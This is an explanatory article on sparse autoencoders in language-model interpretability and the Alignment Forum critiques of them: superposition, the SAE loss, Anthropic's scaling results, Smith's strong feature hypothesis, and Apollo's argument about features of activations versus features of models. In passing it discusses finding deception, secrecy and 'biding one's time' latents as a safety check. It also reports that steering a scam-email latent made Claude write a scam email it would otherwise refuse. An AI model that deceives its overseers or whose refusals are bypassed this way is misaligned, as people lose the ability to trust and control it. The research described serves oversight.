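# Critiques of sparse autoencoder interpretability on the Alignment Forum: the main arguments and the responses

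## What sparse autoencoders are and what was hoped of them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break down the internal activity of a larger one. For each piece of text the larger network reads, the SAE rebuilds that activity as a sum of a few parts drawn from a large learned collection. People can often name what a part represents, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal components. From 2023 SAEs were that field's main hope for understanding language models. From early 2024 critics argued in a series of posts on two linked websites, the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, that the parts may not be the ones the larger network uses, and that simpler methods often do the same jobs as well or better. Some laboratories that had invested heavily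 in SAEs later turned to other work. The method is still in use, and *Mood Matters* (2026), a paper on syntax and safety training, introduces it as a common interpretability tool.

### Neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, a running activation (the residual stream) passes through the whole network, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Most layers also contain a block of simple units, the neurons, each of which produces one number.

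Researchers could easily study a neural network one neuron at a time if each neuron responded to only one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an ideal image classifier in which one neuron fires only for the colour red and another only for a left-facing curve. Real networks seldom work this way. One neuron in the vision model Inception v1 responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and an observer learns very little from seeing one fire.

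The leading explanation is superposition. Under this hypothesis, a model represents more features (properties of the input that matter to its task) than it has neurons or dimensions by giving each feature a direction, which is a particular combination of neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example with two neurons. They can represent five concepts if "dog" is neuron A at 0.5 and neuron B at 0, "apple" is A at 1 and B at 0.5, and the other three concepts are the remaining corners of a pentagon.

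The drawing also shows how concepts can interfere with each other. Seen from the centre of the pentagon, the five concepts are arrows of equal length, 72 degrees apart. If two concepts with a third between them are active together, their arrows add up to one that points exactly at the third, at 0.62 times the normal length, so "dog" and "heart" together look like a weak "apple". The scheme therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur at the same time. That is a fair assumption for language, since hardly any text is about both DNA sequences and Hebrew grammar. A space of thousands of dimensions also has room for a great many directions that barely overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic data with rare features and showed that superposition arises there, along with this kind of interference. According to Astral Codex Ten, one such network had to represent 400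 features with 30 neurons.

Bricken and colleagues first tried to build a model without superposition, but even in models where only one neuron fires at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain the failure with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly after A but otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss (the penalty for poor prediction) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Mixing unrelated things in one neuron therefore improves prediction. The team gave up on changing the model and turned to untangling its activations after training.

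### The algorithm

An SAE relies on several assumptions about those activations, which *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) sets out. Networks compute features from their input, and each feature is a single direction in activation space. An activation is just the sum of its features' directions, each multiplied by a strength, and only a few of the strengths are nonzero on any one input. If these assumptions hold, one can hope to recover both the directions and the strengths from many activations, without labels. Mathematicians call this problem sparse dictionary learning, and an SAE solves it approximately with little compute.

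The SAE has two layers. The first is the encoder, whose units are the latents, and there are usually many more latents than there are numbers in the activation. (The number of latents is the SAE's width.) To find the strength of latent *i* on an activation *x*, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the numbers in *x*, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result by zero. That last step is the ReLU:

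fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The second layer, the decoder, holds one direction *d* for each latent. It multiplies every direction by its latent's strength and adds up the results, together with a fixed offset:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training then adjusts all of these weights, over millions or billions of activations, to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

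The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures the gap between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the active latents' strengths multiplied by a coefficient λ that the researcher picks. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without this penalty, an SAE could reconstruct its input without separating anything. Training could still avoid the penalty, without losing accuracy, by making the strengths tiny and the direction vectors very long. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, prevent this by multiplying each strength by the length of its direction vector before adding them up.

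An activation with two numbers, (2, 0.1), can illustrate the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. A latent with direction (1, 0) and strength 2 reconstructs it as (2, 0), leaving a squared error of 0.01. The L0, the number of latents active on a token, is 1. (Papers report L0 as an average over many tokens.) Adding a second latent with direction (0, 1) and strength 0.1 would reduce the error to zero but raise the L0 to 2. With λ at 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.41 with one latent and 0 + 0.2 × 2.1 = 0.42 with both, so it is lower without the second latent. This is true even if later layers of the network use the missing 0.1, because the loss doesn't measure that.

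The same numbers show a flaw in the L1 penalty. Lowering the strength of the single latent from 2 to 1.9 raises the squared error to 0.02 and reduces the penalty to 0.38, for a total of 0.40. The total is lowest when the strength is underestimated. Researchers call this shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues believed that it significantly harmed their SAEs. Later designs avoid it. A TopK SAE drops the penalty, keeps the *k* largest strengths on each token and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets strengths below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. Its training penalty is on L0 instead of the summed strengths. Shu and colleagues list thirteen variants, most of which keep the basic plan of encoder, sparse middle and decoder.

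Bricken and colleagues tried several more powerful methods of dictionary learning but settled on the SAE, partly because it can handle very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger method might find structure in the activations that the network itself can't access. An SAE's encoder is much like one of the network's own layers, so the network can plausibly detect whatever the encoder can. This argument is sensible, but it shows only that latents could match the network's features.

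Towards Monosemanticity (2023) reported a search for a single number to guide the work, which found nothing satisfactory. The team instead combined reading examples, checking how often latents fired, measuring reconstruction error, and using toy models with a known answer. Templeton and colleagues said much the same the following year, writing that the loss is a proxy and that it isn't clear what the ground truth would be. Much of the later dispute comes from this lack of a satisfactory measure, which also affects the vocabulary. Anthropic, the company behind both papers, calls the units of its SAEs "features". Critics tend to call these units "latents" and use "feature" for something the model represents, because they consider it an open question whether the two match.

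### The founding results

Lee Sharkey and colleagues described SAEs trained on a one-layer transformer before Anthropic did, in interim reports. Bricken and colleagues credit them with focusing on the method while Anthropic was still considering several. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* grew out of the same line of work and appeared in September 2023. One latent in the paper fires only on apostrophes, though not on all of them, since two other latents cover contexts such as "I'll" and "don't".

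Anthropic's paper the next month drew wide attention to the subject. Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, about the simplest language model that nobody could explain. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activations, at widths from 512 to 131,072 latents, and most of their analysis concerns an SAE with 4,096 latents. One of these latents fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and holding the latent at its maximum made the model produce Arabic. No single neuron behaved similarly, and a search of the examples that most strongly activated the neurons found only one snippet of Arabic.

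The team acknowledges choosing this latent because it was easy to check. To assess more typical latents, one team member, Adam Jermyn, rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form even a hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Ratings from one of the paper's own authors are weak evidence for an exact figure, but the gap is very wide, and scoring by a language model also favored the latents.

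They also measured how much of the layer's work the latents capture by replacing the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction. The model kept 79% of the layer's benefit to prediction, and 94.5% with the widest SAE, though they advised considerable caution about these numbers. Wider SAEs also split one latent into several narrower ones, which they saw as a change of resolution and later critics viewed less favorably. The researchers ended optimistically, suggesting that much of the interpretability agenda might now depend on solving a hard engineering and scaling problem of the kind big AI companies are good at.

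Templeton and colleagues took on that problem seven months later with Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the original activations. Many latents were abstract. One fires on misspelt variable names in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on typos in ordinary English. Forcing this latent to a high value made the model report an error in code that had none, and forcing it strongly negative made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

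The best-known latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the SAE was trained only on text. Setting this latent to ten times its normal maximum made the model describe itself as the bridge. This technique, called steering, changes a model's output by adding a direction to its activations, and the result was the most vivid evidence so far that latents play a part in how the model works. Other latents mattered more to safety researchers. The paper reports latents for security holes in code, flattery, secrecy and biding one's time, and several changed the model's behaviour when forced on. Turning up a latent for scam emails made the model write a scam email that it would otherwise have refused to write.

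Much of the same paper is about what was missing. In the widest SAE, 65% of the latents never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. Claude could name every London borough, yet the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. A concept generally had to be common enough in the training text to get its own latent. The researchers thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of a full set of features. Finding all the features in all the layers with their methods would take more computing power than training Claude did.

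### Two hopes

That shortfall matters most for the more ambitious of the two hopes for SAEs. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an informal note by a founder of the field who leads this work at Anthropic, explains this hope. For safety, researchers would like to make claims such as "a model will never lie". Machine learning doesn't normally support such claims, because it measures average performance on a sample of cases, and the worrying case may lie outside the sample. But if researchers had a complete set of the model's features, they could check every one and learn something about all of the model's possible behaviour at once.

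This is called enumerative safety. *Toy Models of Superposition* credits Nelson Elhage with recognising its potential importance, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* describes it as an ambitious dream of the field. Olah called it a "vague, highly speculative idea", so it would be unfair to say Anthropic had promised it.

Checking a model's safety with an SAE requires a complete list of features, since a missing one could be dangerous. The label on each latent has to be right in unusual situations as well as in the typical examples people look at, and whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct has to be harmless. Even then, searching the list for "deception" would not be enough because, as Templeton and colleagues remark, a model that has read many stories of betrayal is bound to represent betrayal. The check would also have to establish when the latent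 fires and what the model does with it. Templeton and colleagues said explicitly that they had found latents that might plausibly be useful for safety, but had not shown that any of them was.

The weaker hope was that SAEs would be useful for exploring models. Most ways of looking inside a model require researchers to guess what they will find. For example, they might choose a concept, collect labelled examples and train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect it in the activations. Olah argues that such searches mislead easily. In a vision model, a probe will find a "dog head" detector one layer too early, where the network represents only snout, fur and eyes, because together these predict a dog's head very well. An SAE doesn't require researchers to choose a concept in advance. Templeton and colleagues say dictionary learning would have avoided a wrong assumption about a network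 trained on the board game Othello, where researchers first looked for "black has a piece here" but the network tracked "the player to move has a piece here".

In one of their examples, Claude was asked to forget a word and claimed to have done so, which a transformer cannot do. Among the latents active just before the reply was one for inner conflict and dilemmas, which nobody had thought to look for. When the researchers increased its activation, the model produced the word and explained that it could not really forget. An SAE also takes a lot of resources to train, but comparatively few to use for each question afterwards. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), from OpenAI, reports that the researchers quickly found a latent for profanity using an SAE on the older model GPT-2, with 131,072 latents, 32 of them active per token. Making the profanity latent's activation negative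 made the model swear much less, except where it was copying from the prompt.

Different evidence counts against each of these two hopes. A single important feature that SAEs reliably miss would be enough to defeat enumerative safety, but it would matter little to someone who wants ideas about what to investigate next. A stronger objection to that second use would be that a probe, or just reading the model's output, leads to the same ideas sooner. Forum arguments about whether SAEs "work" have often failed to distinguish the two hopes.

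### Who argued, and where

LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning that grew up around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned early and prominently about the dangers of advanced AI. The Alignment Forum is its sister site for technical research on making AI systems do what people intend. Only members can post there directly, but their posts also appear on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can reply. Neither site has journal-style peer review. A post may be a weekend's experiment, a philosophical essay or the first draft of a conference paper, and readers often object within hours. Anthropic's staff also take part, and Olah has replied to readers there about the company's views on safety.

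Some of the people who argued about SAEs on these sites were independent researchers or students living on small grants. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), which tests SAEs on models of board games, acknowledges the Long Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and Manifund, all of which fund work on AI risk. Other participants were trainees in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers. Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, and the interpretability team at Google DeepMind both contributed methods and raised doubts.

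Nearly all the critics had worked on SAEs themselves. Sharkey, whose early reports Anthropic credited, later co-founded Apollo. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replicated the 2023 paper on another one-layer model and published his results alongside it. He wrote that the core findings held up, but that more than half of his latents fired extremely rarely and were nearly identical to one another, for reasons he couldn't work out. Joseph Bloom released SAEs for GPT-2 that many others then used. In 2025 all three co-authored *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* with Patrick Leask and others. SAE developers also paid attention to possible flaws in the method. By May 2024 Templeton and colleagues were already citing work on whether SAEs learn combinations of features instead of single ones, and on what goes wrong in the part of the activation that an SAE leaves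 out.

Lewis Smith, another member of the DeepMind team, helped build Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. In his Alignment Forum essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, he identifies *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Interpretability Dreams* as the sources of the plan to check every feature, and doubts that a model has a complete list of features to check.

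## Conceptual arguments: are there true features, and can activations reveal them?

Smith was spending a good part of his working week on SAEs when he published the essay in August 2024, and he did not think the method useless. He was concerned that researchers had found many latents that fit one picture of how networks work and were making plans as if that picture were complete. In January 2025, two researchers at Apollo Research made a different argument, that even if a model has a definite set of features, nobody can identify them from the activations alone. Both arguments rely almost entirely on thought experiments.

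### The strong feature hypothesis

Researchers usually justify SAEs with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions. Smith thinks this hypothesis covers two claims. The weak claim is that networks represent some of what they compute, perhaps a great deal of it, as directions. The strong claim is that they represent everything this way, each thing as a direction with a strength.

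There is good evidence for the weak claim, including the Golden Gate Bridge latent. A few readers doubted even this claim, and Smith replied that he meant only that one can often find uncontroversial examples. More such examples do little to support the strong claim, however, because even a large number of them doesn't show that a claim holds in every case.

Smith then identifies a separate assumption that SAE papers seldom state, which he calls monosemanticity. It holds that each direction represents something a person can understand on its own. This could be false even if the strong claim is true. A computer program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which has a simple job but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a network stored such a counter along some direction, a researcher would not be able to tell what the matching latent represents by reading the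 texts on which it fires. Researchers normally judge latents by reading those texts, so finding the counter would lower an SAE's score.

Together, the strong claim and monosemanticity imply that a large enough catalogue of labelled directions would completely describe the model. This is the strong feature hypothesis, and enumerative safety depends on it. Smith was unsure whether any individual researcher believed all of it, and he wrote in a footnote that he would be glad if readers thought he was attacking a straw man. But parts of it did appear in print, as in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which describes a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which activations are sparse sums of features from one large shared dictionary.

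The idea of a simple concept is also hard to apply. It is unclear whether "dog" is simple or a compound of all the breeds, and whether a network should have one direction for dogs and another for greyhounds or represent greyhounds as a variation on dogs. How an SAE divides up such concepts depends on its width. Leo Gao of OpenAI had already pointed out that a wide enough SAE could learn one latent for every data point. A much narrower SAE might still learn a latent for each combination of colour and shape in a model that represents the two separately.

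Smith also doubts that a direction has one meaning everywhere. In small language models, he found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses. But the same latents seemed to track something narrower, judging by the texts in the whole dataset that activated them most strongly. Following Wittgenstein, he takes a latent to mean whatever the network uses it for, which may vary from one circuit (a part of the network that does a particular job) to another.

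### Knowledge that no part of the network represents

A deeper objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who criticised the assumption that a system which knows something must contain a part that stands for it. A number in a spreadsheet cell is an explicit representation of this kind, and so is an active latent. Dennett argued that much knowledge is tacit, meaning that the system reliably behaves correctly even though no component stands for what it knows.

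A network that makes only legal knight moves in chess could store the rule somewhere and look it up. It could also have a jumble of circuits and rules of thumb that together produce only legal knight moves, in which case there would be no direction for the rule. Smith's starker example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It might prefer move A to move B because it searched 200 moves deep and the positions after A turned out better on average. An observer can read some judgements about the position off the network, but the reason for preferring A lies in the search as a whole, and there may be no component that represents it. Some variable presumably records the final choice, but reading it would reveal only which move AlphaZero is about to make. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside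 a language model, but he uses the example because it clearly shows that a capable system can have reasons for its behaviour that wouldn't appear in any list of its parts.

If he is right, researchers may have been overestimating how many latents are left to find. Claude could name London boroughs for which Templeton and colleagues found no latent, and people took such gaps as a sign that many more features remained. That follows only if every fact a model can recite has its own direction. If the model stores some facts tacitly, a wider SAE won't find latents for them, because none exist.

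Goals are the more worrying case. Many animals behave as though they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but this pattern comes from many separate behaviours, and nothing inside the animal represents the aim. If an AI system pursued a goal in that way, researchers could search all its latents for the goal, find nothing, and wrongly conclude that the system did not pursue it.

Even when a network has an explicit representation, finding it leaves much unexplained. Suppose researchers discover an internal chessboard in a network that plays chess. They still have to explain how the network picks a move on that board, which is about as hard as explaining how it picks one on the real board. Another board inside that one wouldn't help, so the explanation must eventually describe processing that doesn't consist of consulting a representation. Smith applies the same reasoning to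 the Arabic latent. If it only detects Arabic letters, there is little more to explain, but if it also responds to grammar, nearly all of the explanation lies in the computation that leads up to it. Reviewing the essay later, he asked how a concept feature understands a concept, if activating that feature is how the model understands it. By then he thought this objection had probably always been fatal to any version of the hypothesis that includes monosemanticity.

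"Fatal" seems too strong, because a defender can reply that the regress stops. The Arabic latent gets its input from simpler latents, those get theirs from even simpler ones, and the chain ends at the tokens without any step that requires understanding. Whether real networks break down into such simple steps is a factual question, and Smith doubts that they do. The regress does count against treating a list of latents as an explanation in itself. Someone who only wants to detect Arabic text does not need the explanation as long as the latent fires reliably, but they would want to know how it works to judge whether it will stay reliable on unusual text.

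Smith compares the strong feature hypothesis to the symbolic AI of earlier decades, in which programmers wrote out concepts and rules by hand. He writes that symbolic AI failed for a reason, and "it wasn't that there weren't 34 million if statements", a dig at the size of Anthropic's largest SAE. A commenter in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update…*, a LessWrong thread about discouraging results for SAEs, similarly wished that interpretability researchers knew some philosophy of mind, at least so they would recognise approaches that had already failed.

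### Could an experiment refute it?

One reader of Smith's essay doubted that anyone could test the strong hypothesis. If researchers fail to find a tidy set of meaningful directions, the hypothesis may be false, or it may be true but the directions mean nothing to people. Researchers can't tell which is the case with existing techniques. Another reader asked whether any experiment could distinguish the two cases, even in principle.

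Smith thought so. One would need to find a structure that the network clearly uses but that isn't a single direction with a single strength. As an example, he cited a May 2024 paper in which Joshua Engels and others showed that language models arrange the days of the week around a circle. It takes two numbers to give a position on a circle. An SAE can still cover the circle by giving each day its own latent, but the list of active latents then doesn't show that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday, and a network needs that order to count two days forward.

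This is good evidence against the claim that every feature has one dimension. A supporter could respond by allowing two-dimensional features. Smith concedes that defining "feature" more vaguely could rescue the hypothesis, and he calls this a common move. Olah had already proposed a broader notion of linear representation than a single direction, but Smith thinks most of his own arguments still apply to it. Smith likes that the strong hypothesis is easy to refute, and he objects that people so often left it vague.

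In another exchange, a reader asked whether the blocks of neurons in a transformer were already an obvious counterexample, since what they compute isn't linear. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward way to see them. *Toy Models of Superposition* had suggested another view, that everything important the blocks do can be described as approximate operations on directions, and the rest behaves like noise. He thought the field should have been more suspicious of that idea, but then SAEs began finding interpretable latents almost by magic, which looked like confirmation.

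The reader who doubted that existing techniques could test the hypothesis had also worked with others on a large test of steering, which worked badly for many concepts. The reader took this as slight evidence that models don't represent those concepts linearly, but admitted that the conclusion wasn't rigorous. Steering can also fail because the examples used to find the direction were poor. Smith mentioned a prediction that seems more useful. If there is one true set of features, SAEs that are wide enough and well tuned should converge on it, and he knew of no evidence that they do.

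### Features of the activations and features of the model

In Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq suppose, unlike Smith, that a model has a definite set of features. But an SAE learns only from the activations at one layer, with no information about what later layers do with them, so they think it will tend to find features of the activations, which may differ from the features of the model.

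They use "features of the activations" to mean a set of parts that captures the statistics of the activations, for instance one that lets us encode them in as few bits as possible. "Features of the model" are the parts that give the simplest description of the model's own computation. If we draw a diagram with a node for each feature and a line wherever one feature helps to compute another, the right features of the model are those that give the fewest lines and the cleanest separation between circuits.

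One of their examples is a model that takes two numbers, x and y, and computes something from them. In the data, every pair (x, y) lies on a single complicated curve, but the model has not learned this and treats the two numbers as unrelated. The curve is still present in the activations, because activations are a transformation of the data, and a researcher who finds it may well think it is important to the model. Real text contains a vast number of statistical regularities, and a finite model can exploit only some of them. Understanding a model's activations completely could therefore be harder than understanding the model.

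A short forum post on whether SAEs learn the same features as the model applies this worry to language models. In its example, a model was not trained on Wikipedia, but an SAE is trained on the activations that Wikipedia articles produce in it. The SAE may well learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation syntax because that helps reconstruct many activations, even though nothing in the model's training would have led it to set aside a direction for that syntax.

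The post also gives a hypothetical example of how this could go wrong. Researchers train an SAE on a model that plays the strategy games Civilization and Risk, and one latent fires whenever the model deceives an opponent. The model has no feature for deception, only a broader one for power dynamics, and the deceptive moves in these two games happen to cluster in one direction. If the researchers use the latent to detect deception elsewhere, it will miss other deception that arises from the broader feature. The post suggests testing whether latents belong to the model by mixing five real latents with five invented ones that have similar properties, then seeing whether anyone can pick out the real ones without using the dataset.

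Chughtai and Bushnaq's next example also involves a curve, but this time the model uses it. The curve runs through a ten-dimensional space, and an SAE might cover it with 500 latents, each active on one tiny segment. The model instead splits the curve into 100 directions, dividing most of it more coarsely than the SAE does but a few stretches that matter for its task much more finely. Some of the latents will resemble some of the model's directions, but most won't, and the activations don't show which stretches matter. In GPT-2, SAEs trained on the input to the first layer do find latents like these, covering the curve that encodes each token's position in the text. That curve's purpose is easy to guess, but Chughtai and Bushnaq don't expect this to be true in general.

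The most mathematical example is a layer of ten neurons that approximates x². Each neuron multiplies the number x by a weight, adds a constant and applies a ReLU. The next layer computes a weighted sum of the ten results. This sum depends only on the activations' component along one direction in their ten-dimensional space, so changes along the nine directions perpendicular to it don't affect the sum.

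A network can approximate x² with four neurons that compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1), ReLU(x − 2) and ReLU(x − 3), if the next layer combines them with the weights (1, 2, 2, 2). For x = 4, the activations are (4, 3, 2, 1) and the output is 4 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 16. The result is exact for whole numbers from 0 to 4 and close in between. If the weights were (1, 0, 0, 0) instead, the four neurons' activations would be the same, but the network would compute x. An SAE trained on those activations would learn the same latents in both cases, so those latents cannot be used to determine which function the network computes.

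Chughtai and Bushnaq guessed that an SAE or any similar method would return a handful of directions, probably none of them the right one. One reader tried the ten-neuron example with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, and got two dominant directions that reflect how the neurons respond to positive and negative x. The reader did recover the right direction from gradients, which measure how the output changes when each neuron's activation changes. But gradients contain information about the next layer, and Chughtai and Bushnaq's main point is that this information is needed.

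With a single function, a researcher could see from the next layer's weights that only one direction matters. The example therefore grows to 40,000 neurons that compute 80,000 functions, with ten neurons for each. Every neuron takes part in twenty functions on average, and the 80,000 small subspaces overlap. Perhaps one direction in each subspace matters in later layers. An SAE would produce many latents per function, and all of them would seem related to the right subject because they would cluster around that function's neurons. Their top examples would more or less make sense to a person reading them. The mistake would only show up in the next layer, as a tangle of connections between latents.

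### A network that draws animals

An earlier forum comment illustrated the same idea with a sixty-layer model that draws whatever animal the user asks for. The first thirty layers reduce the request to fifty numbers for attributes such as furriness, size and tail length. The other thirty draw a shape from those numbers. An SAE trained on the second half would probably find latents for giraffes and elephants, and a wider one would find latents for fat giraffes. But that half of the network doesn't use the concept of a giraffe. If somebody set the fifty numbers to suitable values by hand, it would draw a unicorn, even if the training data contained none.

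According to the comment, sparsity pushes SAEs away from the right answer here. Good summary variables, like temperature and volume in physics, can all be active at once and in any combination, which is why a few of them can describe a great many states. SAE training penalizes each active latent, so it favors one latent for "giraffe" over fifty that are always on.

Another commenter replied that a language model is very different from this network. It can do a huge number of things but does roughly one of them on any given text, so it doesn't have to represent an animal's height and the mood of a Latin verb at the same time. Even if the model describes animals with fifty attributes, those attributes are usually inactive because most text isn't about drawing animals. An SAE also has a limited number of latents to spread over all these tasks, so it may do better with fifty latents for the attributes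 than with a thousand for individual animals. This is a good reason to think that the animal network exaggerates the problem. How much it exaggerates depends on how many latents an SAE has for each task, and SAEs have been getting wider.

A later version of the example, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, avoids this reply. Its model has features for 1,000 animals as well as for the fifty attributes, and it uses both. Some circuits read the "elephant" direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read "furriness" to work out whether a guest with allergies will be comfortable, or "size" for houses and economies as well as animals. The elephant direction is a mixture of the fifty attribute directions, with a typical weight of 1/√50, or about 0.14, on each. It overlaps so little with any one attribute that circuits can read either kind of feature without much interference.

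Every feature in this model is a single direction, but together the features can't form a dictionary from which an SAE could build activations. The activation equals the sum of the active animal directions, each times its strength, and it also equals the same kind of sum over the fifty attribute directions. A dictionary with all 1,050 directions at their proper strengths therefore adds up to twice the activation. Halving every strength fixes the total, but then a circuit that uses "elephant" gets about half its input from the elephant latent and the other half from the fifty attribute latents, so every circuit looks complicated. A dictionary of animals alone makes the circuits for animal facts look simple and the others look hopelessly complicated, and a dictionary of attributes does the reverse. Bushnaq suspects that such conflicts are common, since a language model seems to consist of many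 circuits and he sees little reason why they should all use the same dictionary.

Readers objected strongly to this example, and *All of Lucius Bushnaq's Comments + Replies* names several of them. The user chanind argued that an elephant that is only a sum of attributes isn't a feature in its own right, and that an SAE should learn the attributes. Bushnaq replied that even if people called the attributes basic, they would still struggle to recognise a circuit for elephant facts in a diagram made of attributes, just as they would in one made of neurons.

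Adam Newgas sided with chanind, using an example in which further training teaches the model the Scrabble score of each animal's name, which it stores as a new attribute. An old circuit that encodes elephants' fear of mice still checks for grey, big, mammal and so on. A new circuit would also check for a high Scrabble score, so the two circuits would no longer read the same "elephant". If the model had a separate label for elephants, both circuits would still read that label. Bushnaq didn't think his own case depended on this detail. He suggested that the conflict should remain even if the model were given fifty extra dimensions in which each animal has a random position.

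That repair seems to weaken the argument more than Bushnaq acknowledges. The random position works as a label for each animal, and a dictionary of 1,000 labels and fifty attributes adds up to the activation, as chanind had already proposed in the same thread. The conflict then remains only for circuits that read an animal's label and its attributes together as one direction. Real models may have many such circuits, but the example doesn't show that they do.

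### Replies and rejoinders

Several readers of Chughtai and Bushnaq's post accepted its examples but thought its title was unfair. A common reply was that researchers can already test whether a model uses a feature by changing it while the model is running and seeing what happens to the output. Golden Gate Claude is a well-known example. If a latent reflects a curve that the model ignores, changing it should have no systematic effect. One commenter added that a reliable test would be valuable even if it couldn't find features by itself, because researchers could try many methods and keep those whose features pass.

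The critics accepted that interventions give some evidence but considered this too modest an aim. Researchers often don't know how removing or amplifying a latent should change the model's behavior if the latent is a real feature. A direction close to a real feature will also produce nearly the same effects as the feature itself. In the four-neuron network, for example, pushing the activation along (0, 1, 1, 1) changes the output in a sensible-looking way, although the network reads the direction (1, 2, 2, 2). Interventions can therefore rule out latents that do nothing, which addresses much of the worry about structure in the data that the model doesn't use, but they are a much weaker test of whether a latent is one of the model's own units.

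A trained language model may also have less unused structure in its activations than the first curve example suggests. A forum commenter argued that most clusters in the activations should correspond to something the model has learned to use, because training rewards the model for predicting the next token and almost any regularity in text helps with that. The argument is stronger for common patterns than for rare ones, because a model with limited capacity can't learn every pattern.

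The longest exchange was about whether it matters if latents are the model's own units. One commenter argued that SAEs are valuable mainly because they give people a readable description. If the model represents "red" and "square" separately but the SAE has a latent for red squares, a researcher still learns that the model represents both, and can work out how much redness contributes to the output by adding the contributions of red squares and red circles. The commenter also argued that the model doesn't compute in English, so every readable description is a translation, and several translations can be correct.

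The reply was that the same defence would cover the raw neurons. Neurons describe an activation perfectly, which no SAE does, and every feature of the model is some combination of them. With enough information about later layers, one could reconstruct the real features from neurons too. But a decomposition is meant to find the right combinations, and researchers who must consult the rest of the model to find them have conceded that the activations of one layer aren't enough.

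This is a strong answer to the claim that any description with the right information will do, but it doesn't answer the point about readability. People can't tell from looking at the neurons that a model is representing a red square, so a method that lets them see this achieves something even if the model divides things up differently. The commenter insisted on the difference between containing information and making it readable, but admitted doubting whether SAEs produce readable descriptions. Failing to capture everything the model represents in terms people can understand would be a bigger problem for SAEs than getting the model's internal structure wrong.

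### Beyond the activations of one layer

Chughtai and Bushnaq suggest three ways to give a method the information it lacks. Researchers could build in a guess about what form a model's features take, use activations or gradients from more than one layer, or decompose the weights instead of the activations.

Guessing the form of a model's features is admittedly circular, because researchers had hoped to learn that form by decomposing activations. In a sense, every SAE already contains such a guess. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows mathematically that each SAE design builds in assumptions about how a model encodes concepts, and that these affect which concepts the SAE can detect. Switching to another design can reveal new concepts or hide ones found earlier. Researchers can't identify a model's features without assuming something about them, so they need a way to find out when an assumption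 is wrong.

Several existing methods use more than the activations at one layer. A transcoder resembles an SAE but learns to predict a block of neurons' output from its input, so its latents have to reflect the computation in between. A crosscoder uses one set of latents to reconstruct the activations of several layers at once. An end-to-end SAE is trained to preserve the model's final output when its reconstruction replaces the original activation, which favors leaving out information that later layers don't use. Attribution dictionary learning applies the sparsity penalty to the latents' estimated effects on the output.

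The authors consider these steps in the right direction but doubt that any of them, in its basic form, deals with all their examples. They agreed with one reader's example, in which the data lie on a curve and a block of neurons only rotates the space. A transcoder or crosscoder would do best by learning latents for segments of the curve, although the block's computation doesn't depend on the curve. A basic transcoder might also struggle with x², because it would have to combine many latents to produce it. End-to-end training should, in principle, handle unused structure better, since a latent that doesn't affect the output doesn't reduce the loss. But it still rewards sparsity, so it can favour a latent for red squares over separate latents for red and square.

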